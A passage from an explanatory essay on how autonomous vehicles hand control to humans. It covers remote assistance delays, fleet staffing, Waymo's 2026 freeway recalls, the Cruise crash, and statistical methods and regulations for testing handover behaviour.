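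The car can also reject advice. This helps only if it can recognise bad advice, but a car usually asks because it couldn't work out the answer itself. Every company Senator Markey questioned claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office responded that an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car "casts doubt on this claim".

### Delay and lost connections

The median one-way delay for messages between Waymo's cars and its remote assistance centres is about 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 for those abroad, according to Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026). Images have to reach the worker and the answer has to come back, so a typical round trip takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, plus the worker's thinking time. At 65 mph, a car travels about 9 to 15 metres during the round trip alone. That delay would be a serious handicap for a remote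 driver, but it hardly matters to someone confirming that a road is closed. The medians don't show how slow the worst connections are.

A lost connection also does more harm in remote driving than when the human is only giving advice. A car receiving advice is still controlled by its software, so it can continue, wait or stop. A remotely driven car loses its driver and needs an automatic way to stop, which has to work in the situation that was too hard for the software.

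There is no common limit on delay. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that companies seem to decide for themselves how much delay is unsafe.

### How many workers a fleet needs

Suppose 1,000 vehicles each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes a worker two minutes. The average number of busy workers is

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{2}{60} \approx 33.$$

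An operator with exactly 33 workers would fall further and further behind. With 40, about one request in five would have to wait, and the average wait across all requests would be only about three seconds. (This comes from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive independently and vary in length.)

Now suppose one event causes 200 vehicles to request help at once. About 33 of the 40 workers are already busy, so seven vehicles get an immediate answer and 193 wait. The workers finish 20 requests a minute, so the last of these vehicles waits almost ten minutes. About 17 ordinary requests a minute keep arriving, so the backlog shrinks by only about three a minute and takes nearly an hour to clear. Ten more workers would cut that to about 22 minutes, but they would have little to do on a normal day.

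The chance that a human is ready in time depends partly on how many other vehicles are requesting help. A vehicle programmed to assume this chance is fixed will request help too readily during a surge, when each request also delays the others.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 workers on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, about half of them in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Seventy people can give each vehicle 1.4 minutes of attention per hour. In the example, a fleet of that size would keep 100 people busy, so Waymo's cars must need less help on average. The comparison is rough because some cars are parked or charging and some workers are emergency specialists. The size of the difference is unknown. Markey asked the companies how often people intervene and criticised them for refusing to answer.

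### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes sent requests for a worker to confirm that they were making the safest choice. Waymo said the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, which created a backlog and delayed some responses, as quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

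As in the example, the requests had a common cause. An unnecessary confirmation ordinarily takes a few seconds of a worker's time, but during the outage, cars that could handle the junctions had to wait for permission to cross them. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer checks. That should reduce the backlog next time, but humans will also check fewer of the junctions where the car is wrong.

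Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so workers might have to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the system treats each car separately. A car stuck behind another robotaxi can't act on a worker's answer, so requests also take longer to resolve in a jam than the two minutes in the example.

### Fleet-DAgger

When there are too few people to help every robot, someone has to choose which robots get help first. *Fleet-DAgger*, by Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), studies this choice for a large fleet of robots that share one policy and a small group of people who can take control of them. At each step, a *priority function* scores how much each robot needs help, and the robots with the highest scores get it. Robots with a score of zero continue without help. The shared policy learns from every correction, so helping one robot can reduce future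 requests from all of them.

The researchers' own priority function is based on whether a robot is stuck and needs a reset, how uncertain its policy is and how likely it is to fail. They judged each method by its *return on human effort*, which compares the fleet's total reward with the amount of help it used. In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors (trained programs standing in for people), their method's return was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. They also tested it on four real robot arms that pushed blocks with help from two remote people.

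Each simulated robot worked on its own copy of the task, so one that was waiting for help never blocked another. Robotaxis can block traffic, so their priority function would also have to account for what is behind each car. A car with slight uncertainty and an ambulance behind it should get help before a car with high uncertainty on an empty side street.

### Harm after a stop

A minimal risk manoeuvre can itself injure someone. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

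In its recall filing that November, Cruise explained that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore tried to get out of traffic, which would have been reasonable after a scrape with another car, when it should have stayed still.

The car in this crash would have done less harm if it had stayed where it first stopped, which is a reason not to move again after a collision. A car that may have hit a person should stay still until someone has checked around and under it, even if it blocks a lane.

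Staying still can also cause harm, especially when emergency crews need the road. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (March 2026) describes a police officer having to move a Waymo car manually at the scene of a shooting in Austin. He took about 30 seconds to get in and nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automation and drive to a nearby garage. The episode lasted less than three minutes, but it occupied an officer during an emergency.

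California has responded by requiring companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can also send an electronic request for a company's vehicles to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. To meet these deadlines, a company needs staff who are free to answer calls during a surge and cars that can still move.

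### Why stopping is usually the best default

A car can stop without a network connection, an available worker or a full understanding of the scene. Slowing down also reduces the harm if the car misjudges what is ahead, because halving its speed removes three quarters of its kinetic energy. A stopped car can still ask for advice, wait or move on, but it may lose those options if it continues into a hazard.

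A needless stop usually causes delay, while wrongly continuing can kill someone. The stops during the power cut were disruptive mainly because there were so many and they lasted so long. Operators can reduce the number and length of stops by cutting unnecessary requests and sending people to recover cars quickly, without making cars more likely to continue when uncertain.

A car that can still drive should usually continue slowly to somewhere safer rather than stop on a railway crossing, in a tunnel or in a fast lane just beyond a bend. It needs to detect the problem early so that it can start looking for a place to stop while it still has several to choose from.

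An automated vehicle can recognise that it may have reached its limits and still fail to stop. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, Waymo acknowledged that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane that could be impassable and "slow but not stop".

### Waymo's closed freeway lanes in 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. A year later, it had withdrawn them everywhere because its cars kept entering lanes closed for construction.

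The first events in the record occurred in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo describes them in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced measures including better awareness of closures.

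On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Its Safety Board decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo filed the recall on 17 June.

The remedy, described in the updated filing of 2 July, was new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. All driverless vehicles had received it by 29 June. Waymo dates the resumption of freeway operations to 25 June, while Walford (2026), in *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*, cites a report that rides resumed in late July. Both dates could be right if the cars returned to freeways before they carried paying passengers there.

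Waymo's cars began entering closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. The company's second freeway recall lists eight cases between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off by cones.

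Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that "recurring incursions" into active construction zones made the cars' freeway operations an imminent hazard. The DMV cited three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. These may be the three from 9 November, although Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November.

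The DMV also cited a Waymo car that tried to pass a police *traffic break* on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across the lanes to hold back everyone behind them (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo car slowed only after an officer moved to block it.

Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November it filed the second freeway recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles, and a separate recall about officers directing traffic by hand. At the end of November it was still working on a fix for the closed-lane problem and keeping its driverless cars off freeways. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It has given no date for their return.

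The table sorts the incidents by whether the car failed to recognise its limit or recognised it and chose badly.

| Incident | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Phoenix, April: six entries | Failed to recognise the closure signs |
| Bay Area, May: seven entries | Failed to recognise the zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both |
| October and November: eleven entries | Recognised closed lanes improperly and failed to avoid them |
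| Traffic break, November | Probably detected the patrol cars but misunderstood what they were doing |
| Officer directing traffic | Followed the officer's directions at first, then collided after losing sight of the officer |

The last two rows are partly inference. In the officer's case, Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports only that something temporarily obstructed the officer after the car had followed directions. A human driver would normally assume the officer was still there. Waymo finished a software update for this problem on 6 November, before filing the recall.

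Waymo wrote "and/or" between the two causes in the May entries, so outsiders can't tell how many cars detected the construction zone and drove into it anyway. The two causes need different fixes. If a car detected the cones but prioritised another hazard, engineers can change its priorities. If it didn't recognise the closure, nothing would prompt it to slow down, stop or request help, as with the robot policies that fail confidently. Extra remote workers wouldn't help in that case, because they wait for the car to contact them.

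The June filing mentions no request for remote assistance before any of the April or May entries. The July update lets workers do more once a car has entered a construction zone. That could shorten an incident, but people working in the lane would already have been in danger.

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo kept operating after quick fixes for flooded roads, stopped school buses and construction zones, and had further incidents each time. He doubts that a company can track all road hazards well enough to steer its cars around them. Waymo describes its recalls as standard steps in improving the system. Koopman was writing about the spring entries, and the autumn ones strengthen his case because they followed a full software remedy as well as the quick fix.

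The school bus problem is also unresolved. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether a software update from late 2025 had worked. Waymo had said the update fixed the problem, but its cars committed most of the violations afterwards.

### Overall crash data

Potter reports that, by the company's figures, Waymo's cars have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers, across all the miles driven without a human at the wheel. That distance was more than 170 million miles by June 2026, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Waymo also reports no collisions or injuries when its cars entered closed lanes in the autumn.

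These figures are good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers overall, even with the mistakes included, but much weaker evidence about construction zones. Public freeway rides were available for only part of one year and in only five areas, so most of the miles probably come from other roads. Eleven entries without a collision are also too few to be reassuring. Even if one entry in five led to a collision, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing none in eleven.

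The crash rate also leaves out harm that doesn't involve a collision, such as a blocked ambulance or a road crew that has to jump clear. To measure how well the cars recognise this limit, researchers would need to know how many closures the cars passed correctly as well as how many they entered, but Waymo's June filing gives only the number entered.

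## How can handover behaviour be tested?

A list of incidents doesn't show how often a machine recognises its limits, because it leaves out the times when the machine did. A test has to count both successes and failures. It also has to record what the human does next, since a well-timed request to take over achieves little if the person then makes things worse.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Why it isn't enough alone |
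|---|---|---|
| Missed requests | Share of situations needing help in which the agent didn't ask | An agent that always asks scores perfectly |
| Needless requests | Share of requests made when the agent would have coped, and their number per hour | An agent that never asks scores perfectly |
| Warning time | Time from the request until the agent can no longer cope | People may ignore very early requests |
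| Success of the pair | Share of all tasks that end acceptably, whoever finishes them | An unusually able human can hide a poor agent |
| Human effort | Time spent in control, watching, and getting back to other work | Effort is lowest when nobody helps |
| Harm after a handover | Injuries, damage and near misses during the transfer and for a set time afterwards | The total depends on how long testers keep counting |

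Reducing missed requests usually means more needless ones, so comparing two agents requires a weight for each kind of error. *PACT* (2026), which trains a robot assistant to ask questions, applies one penalty for acting wrongly without asking and another for interrupting the person. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions, one agent asks 100 questions and makes 5 errors without asking, while another asks 300 questions and makes 2 such errors. If an error is as bad as 20 interruptions, the first agent is better, with a total penalty of 200 against 340. If it is as bad as 100, the second is better, with 500 against 600.

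Tests should report the share of warnings that are shorter than a slow driver needs, as well as the average warning time. A car that gives 20 seconds' warning half the time and 4 seconds the other half averages 12 seconds, but many drivers would not take over in time after a 4-second warning.

Testers should keep recording harm well after the handover. Drivers in Gothenburg took about 15 seconds to return to their normal attention to the road, and the Cruise robotaxi dragged the pedestrian after it had stopped once.

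### The curve of errors against coverage

*Coverage* is the share of cases the agent keeps for itself. If the agent acts only when its confidence $c_j$ is at least $\tau$, then over $N$ cases

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}[c_j\ge\tau],\qquad \text{error}(\tau)=\frac{\text{failures among the cases kept}}{\text{number of cases kept}}.$$

Raising the confidence threshold $\tau$ lowers coverage, the share of cases the agent keeps. If the confidence score is informative, raising $\tau$ also lowers the error rate on those cases, and plotting error rate against coverage shows how much the error rate falls as the agent hands over more cases. Suppose an agent would fail in 100 of 1,000 cases. If it keeps all of them, its error rate is 10%. If it keeps the 800 most confident cases and fails in 24, the error rate at 80% coverage is 3%. If it keeps the top 500 and fails in 5,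 the error rate at 50% coverage is 1%. With an uninformative score, the error rate would stay near 10% at any coverage.

The curve weights all failures equally and averages over every kind of situation, so it can hide a rare and dangerous weakness. For example, a car that keeps control in 9,500 situations and fails in 19 of them has an error rate of 0.2%. If 20 of those situations were closed lanes and the car failed in 15 of them, its error rate for closed lanes is 75%. Testers can find such a weakness only by plotting separate curves for different kinds of situation or by giving dangerous failures more weight.

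A confidence score can also do well on one measure and badly on another. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation* (Du, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) evaluates scores by the decisions a robot would base on them. It checks whether the right answer is among the options, whether confidence matches accuracy, how accuracy changes with coverage, and how confidence is spread over the options.

In one study, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small vision-language model, to predict people's next actions from first-person kitchen videos. The model produced five lists of ten guesses for each clip, and the researchers tried several ways of merging them. Merging by how often each action ranked above each of the others was best at getting the right action into the final ten. It also kept accuracy higher when the system acted only on confident predictions. But its confidence in the top guess was the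 worst calibrated, while a single unmerged list was the best calibrated. A developer who looked only at calibration error would therefore have rejected the method that was better for deciding when to act. The videos were recordings, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to a robot that acted on a wrong guess.

### The missing outcome

When a driver takes over and nothing bad happens, the driver may have prevented a crash or interrupted a car that was handling the situation. As a Tesla driver quoted in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) said, "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened." Without knowing what would have happened without the takeover, testers can't count needless handover requests or work out how the agent would have done on the cases it handed over.

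*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) treats testing handovers as a standard problem in measuring cause and effect. Each case has two possible outcomes, one if the machine decides and one if the human does, and the effect of deferring is the difference between them. For software that labels hate speech, engineers can often see both outcomes, because they can run the model on the deferred posts without publishing its answers. For a car, they can see only one, because it can't both hand over control and keep driving itself.

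If only one outcome is available for each case, either the car's or the human's, Palomba and colleagues compare cases just on either side of the threshold for deferring. Suppose a car hands over when its estimated risk of failure reaches 10%. If the car succeeds in 91% of the cases just below the threshold, and humans succeed in 96% of those just above, then handing over raises success by about five percentage points for cases near the threshold. The comparison doesn't measure the effect for cases with an estimated risk of 50%. It also requires that nothing else changes at the threshold. If the car slows down whenever it hands over, the five points include the effect of slowing.

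Testing a robot only on the periods when nobody helped can overstate how well it works alone. Jiang and colleagues measured how well their exploring robot progressed alone using only stretches when it wasn't following a person's directions. People tend to help where the ground is difficult, so those stretches may be easier than average. Unanswered requests for help are more informative, because the robot has to continue without it. The rewards used to train that robot treated an unanswered request as justified if the robot stayed stuck and as needless if it made progress.

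### Estimating what the agent would have done

Engineers can reconstruct a takeover in a simulator and let the software keep driving. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for takeovers during the 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. The simulator started with the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data, and ran the same version of the software as the car. If the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of another road user, the engineers replaced that path with a model of how the other person would have reacted.

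When a takeover is replayed in simulation without the operator's intervention, other road users need to respond to the car rather than repeat their recorded behaviour. Schwall and colleagues describe a car that slows for a pedestrian who is not going to cross, so the operator takes over and speeds up again. In a replay that uses recorded behaviour, the car keeps slowing and the vehicle behind appears to hit it, because that vehicle's driver had no reason to brake in the original drive. Some simulations use fixed behaviour, such as the one in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), where the other vehicle keeps to its predetermined path whatever the automated car does.

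Waymo reported 47 contacts with other road users or objects, over a distance that included 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. Only 18 of these contacts really happened and the other 29 were simulated, so a count of real collisions would have missed more than half. But the simulated contacts depend on Waymo's own model of human reactions, which gave a single response to each event, although real drivers vary. Schwall and colleagues call such results informative but not definitive. According to *XMind* (2026), a paper on automated driving, more recent research still shows how hard it is to predict what follows when a car acts differently.

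A more direct method is to let the agent continue when failure would be harmless. A robot arm that handles foam blocks could carry on alone in a random 10% of the cases where it would normally ask for help. If it did this 40 times and succeeded in 30, about three quarters of its requests were probably needless, with a 95% range of roughly 59% to 87%. Because the cases are chosen at random, this evidence is the most trustworthy, but only for harmless tasks. A robot that can handle foam blocks may still need help with glasses, and a car approaching an inflatable target on a test track faces a simpler scene than it would on a motorway.

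*Off-policy estimation* uses records made under one handover rule to estimate how another would have performed. It needs a record of how likely the old rule was to choose each option. Suppose a robot faced 1,000 uncertain situations, carried on in a randomly chosen 100 and succeeded in 70. Each of those 100 stands for ten, so a rule that always carried on would have succeeded in about 70% of the situations. In general, the estimate is

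$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf{1}[a_i=\pi(x_i)]}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the result in case $i$, $a_i$ is what the agent did, $\pi(x_i)$ is what the new rule would do, and $\mu(a_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability with which the old rule chose $a_i$.

The method fails for any kind of case that the old rule always handed over, because no record shows the agent handling one. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that data shaped by human decisions usually have such gaps, since people tend to make the same choice in the clearest cases, which in driving are the obvious dangers. Palomba and colleagues consider it impractical to have a deferring system choose at random. Long tasks are also a problem. If the old rule was a coin toss at each of 20 steps, only about one run in a million would match a given new rule at every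 step.

Off-policy estimates therefore work best for frequent, low-risk choices, such as whether to ask which bowl someone meant. Engineers have little alternative to simulation for dangerous events on the road, so they also need to test the simulation's assumptions about other people.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers put an agent into 300 situations in which it should ask for help, and it asks every time. If its true miss rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

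$$p = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099.$$

If 300 trials produce no misses, testers can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. A single miss would raise that bound to about 1.6%. In general, $n$ trials without a miss give an upper bound of about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials, and 0.01% takes about 30,000.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers repeat each of ten scenes 30 times and the agent always responds to a scene in the same way, they have only ten independent results, and the upper bound is about 26%.

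The bound applies only to situations like those in the test. A car that asks for help in 300 kinds of fog could still miss every closed lane. Waymo's 2026 recalls suggest that this can happen even to a car with a good overall record. The bound also applies only to the software version tested, because an update may change the agent's behaviour. An agent that always asked for help would pass, so testers also need a matching set of situations in which it should carry on. They should also compare the agent with simple rules, since calling the expert at random was hard to beat in YRC-Bench.

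### Testing the human and the machine together

*Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early paper on learning to defer, argues for judging the output of the whole system instead of the model alone. This matters even more in driving, where the quality of the machine affects how people behave. Suppose one car needs help 100 times in a million kilometres and its drivers cope with 95% of the requests, leaving 5 failures. A better car needs help only 40 times over the same distance, but its drivers have become less attentive and cope with 80%, leaving 8. Tests of the cars alone would favour the second car, even though it leads to more failures.

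Researchers have no agreed way to measure how well people take over control. In *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 experiments published up to January 2020. They list ten definitions of when a takeover ends, with steering thresholds that range from 0.25° to 10°. If a driver turns the wheel steadily at 10° per second, those two thresholds give takeover times almost a second apart. Only seven of the 71 papers counted collisions, while 19 reported how much the car wandered within its lane.

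The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how well a takeover went and no accepted criterion for choosing among them. Some researchers rate a takeover more highly if the driver keeps a long minimum *time to collision*, the time left before the car would hit the obstacle at its current speed. Others object that drivers often achieve this by braking abruptly. The choice of measure can change which time budget is recommended. One study concluded that 45 seconds was better than 15 because of how older people felt about it, while another, which looked for both safety and efficiency, found 10 seconds acceptable.

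I think a takeover test should at least report how many people never responded, how long the slowest 5% took, how much time remained once people had control, and how many collisions or near misses followed. It should also define when the takeover ends.

Simulated people allow many more trials than real ones. Before running their study with real supervisors, Jiang and colleagues built models of novice and expert operators from the behaviour of 27 people and used them to test when a robot should ask for help. The models predict where a person would direct the robot, but not whether a week of needless requests would make that person stop answering, so longer trials with real people are still necessary.

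### A test sequence

Engineers should start with tests that are easy to control and repeat, then add the human and finally the fleet. Regulation 157, the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, contains versions of several of these tests:

1. Take the agent to its known limits. Makers of lane-keeping systems must declare these limits, and the approval authority then chooses combinations of speed, road curvature and obstacle to test. One test has the vehicle ahead swerve to reveal a stationary car, much like the experiments in which drivers crashed. Another checks for needless reactions, by making sure the car doesn't brake hard for a manhole cover or a small branch.
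2. Inject faults. The authority must feed false signals into at least one component to imitate a failure. It doesn't have to test several failures at once, although a storm could both blind a camera and cut a network connection.
3. Show the agent unfamiliar scenes. The authority may require an assessment of faded lane markings, a driver going the wrong way, or emergency workers directing traffic. It can accept a simulation or documents instead of a physical test. Engineers should keep these scenes out of the data they use to train the agent and set its thresholds, or the scenes will no longer be unfamiliar.
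4. Leave the request unanswered. The authority checks that the car asks for a takeover when the driver is absent or unbuckled, and performs a minimal risk manoeuvre if nobody responds. Testers should also try partial responses, such as a hand on the wheel with eyes still on a phone, and wrong ones, such as a sudden turn towards another car.
5. Send many requests at once. A test of one vehicle can't reveal a queue. An operator could replay the requests from the San Francisco power cut with its normal number of workers on duty, and measure the longest wait and the number of cars blocking a road.
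6. Keep monitoring once the agent is in use. Makers must track safety-relevant incidents, report critical ones to the authority and update their vehicles when they find a gap.

Simulation can add test cases that would be too dangerous or rare to stage, but it can't replace the track and road tests required under Regulation 157. Manufacturers who use it must show that its results match those of physical tests. A June 2026 proposal for the new global rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would also have manufacturers document what each simulation tool is for and where it stops being reliable.

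### Safety cases and incident reports

No single test shows that a system is safe, so makers combine their evidence in a safety case. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes its parts as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. A claim might be that the car stops safely if the driver doesn't respond. The evidence could include 300 track tests with an unresponsive driver, and the argument would have to explain why those tests represent the roads where people will use the car. The argument is usually the hardest part to defend. If all the tests took place on dry, straight roads, even good results wouldn't show that the car stops safely on wet or curved ones.

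Regulation 157 requires the manufacturer to show that the system doesn't increase risk compared with manual driving, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario, so that a good average can't make up for high risk in one scenario. A car with an excellent overall record that failed to handle most lane closures would meet only the overall requirement.

California now requires a safety case as well, under rules approved in April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that makers must keep refining the safety case throughout the system's life. They can choose among recognised safety methods and must describe how their evidence supports the case, but they needn't submit all the evidence. This keeps the documents manageable, but the regulator has to ask for more to check a particular claim.

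Incident reports test the safety case against events its writers didn't foresee. Under the new UN rules, manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences, and a single report can disprove a claim that something never happens. For handovers, a useful report would record when the agent detected the problem, when it asked the human to take over, what the human did and when the danger began. Investigators could then determine whether the agent asked too late or the human responded too slowly.

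Test distance is weaker evidence than it may appear. California's new rules require a light vehicle to complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). If a car completed 50,000 miles without a given kind of failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate of that failure would be one every 16,700 miles. An average US driver covers that distance in about 16 months.

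### Why disengagement counts are a poor measure

A *disengagement* is a switch from automated to manual driving. For years, manufacturers testing automated cars in California had to report disengagements, and people often used miles per disengagement to rank companies. Rules approved in April 2026 dropped the requirement. The DMV says the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

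Most disengagements don't prevent a crash. Waymo counted every switch to manual driving, whatever the reason, and in simulations of its 2019 driving, more than 99.9% of these would have led to no contact if the car had continued. The number of disengagements also depends on the operator and the road, so a company can reduce it by testing on easy streets or by telling operators to wait longer before they intervene, though waiting longer could make testing more dangerous. The definition was also open to interpretation. Schwall and colleagues wrote that "disengagement" in some Californian regulations covered only certain safety-relevant events, whereas the DMV says makers had to report any deactivation.

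California now collects data on vehicles that get stuck, hard braking, and system failures that cause a test driver to take over. These figures are more relevant to safety, but the failure count still depends on someone judging why the driver took over, and it leaves out cars with nobody at the wheel. A driverless car that enters a closed lane without detecting a problem adds to neither the disengagement count nor the failure count. Police can now send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, so the error may be recorded that way if an officer sees it.
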